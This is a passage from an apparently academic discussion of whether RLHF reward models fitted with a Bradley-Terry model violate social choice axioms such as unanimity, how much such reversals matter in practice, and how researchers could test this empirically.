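Average utility is not a neutral standard either, because it assumes that a unit of utility counts the same for everyone and ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities together ranks the first higher. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

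### How much a violation matters

Distortion bounds and axioms both describe what can happen on worst-case data. An and Du criticise social choice theory in general for this, since its guarantees usually ignore how real data are distributed. A proof that the BTL fit can reverse a unanimous preference does not show how often it does so, or how much anyone loses.

The known reversals among training answers involve pairs with nearly identical features, and some are trivial. In the six-answer example, the fit puts c above c′ by 0.004 points. With β at 0.1, this gap changes the odds between them by 4%, and each voter would gain only 0.01 from getting c′ instead of c. The reversal on the new answer (−1, 2) matters far more. Training would multiply the odds against it by about 108, although every voter prefers it to c.

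Answers with similar features can also differ in important ways. Two medical answers may be identical except that one gives ten times the correct dose. If the features barely reflect this difference, the comparison has little influence on the fit, even though every annotator would choose the same answer. Whether reward models make such mistakes depends on what their features capture, which the theorems do not cover.

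Halpern and colleagues defend the study of unanimity on other grounds. They accept that perfect agreement is rare, but consider it the strongest signal of consensus the data can contain, and every standard voting rule respects it. A method that can ignore this signal may also handle weaker ones badly. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that violating unanimity causes harm.

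There is a little evidence on how often fitted rewards reverse unanimous preferences. In Nasipuri and colleagues' data, linear BTL rewards reversed between 2% and 8% of the preferences shared by all five people who ranked the statements, depending on the number of features. But if 80% of a population prefers one statement, five random members will agree about a third of the time, so some of those reversals may have contradicted only a majority of the population.

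Developers often measure RLHF's success by how frequently people prefer the new model's answers to an older model's. This measure is a pooled share of votes, as is the Borda count, so a method that ranks answers by Borda count should do well on it even if it repeatedly overrules consistent majorities or serves a minority badly. Success measured this way is therefore weak evidence that the violations do little damage.

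A more direct test would start with answers written by the trained model, because users would experience reversals among those answers. A large, representative group would judge the same pairs, then judge some of them again a few weeks later to separate stable preferences from mistakes. Researchers could then count how often the reward model ranks answers against stable, nearly unanimous preferences, and check whether training made the less popular answers more frequent. To test a repair, they would train two language models that differ only in how the votes were combined and have users choose between their answers blind. They would need to report results separately for each group of users, since an average could hide that one group was worse off.
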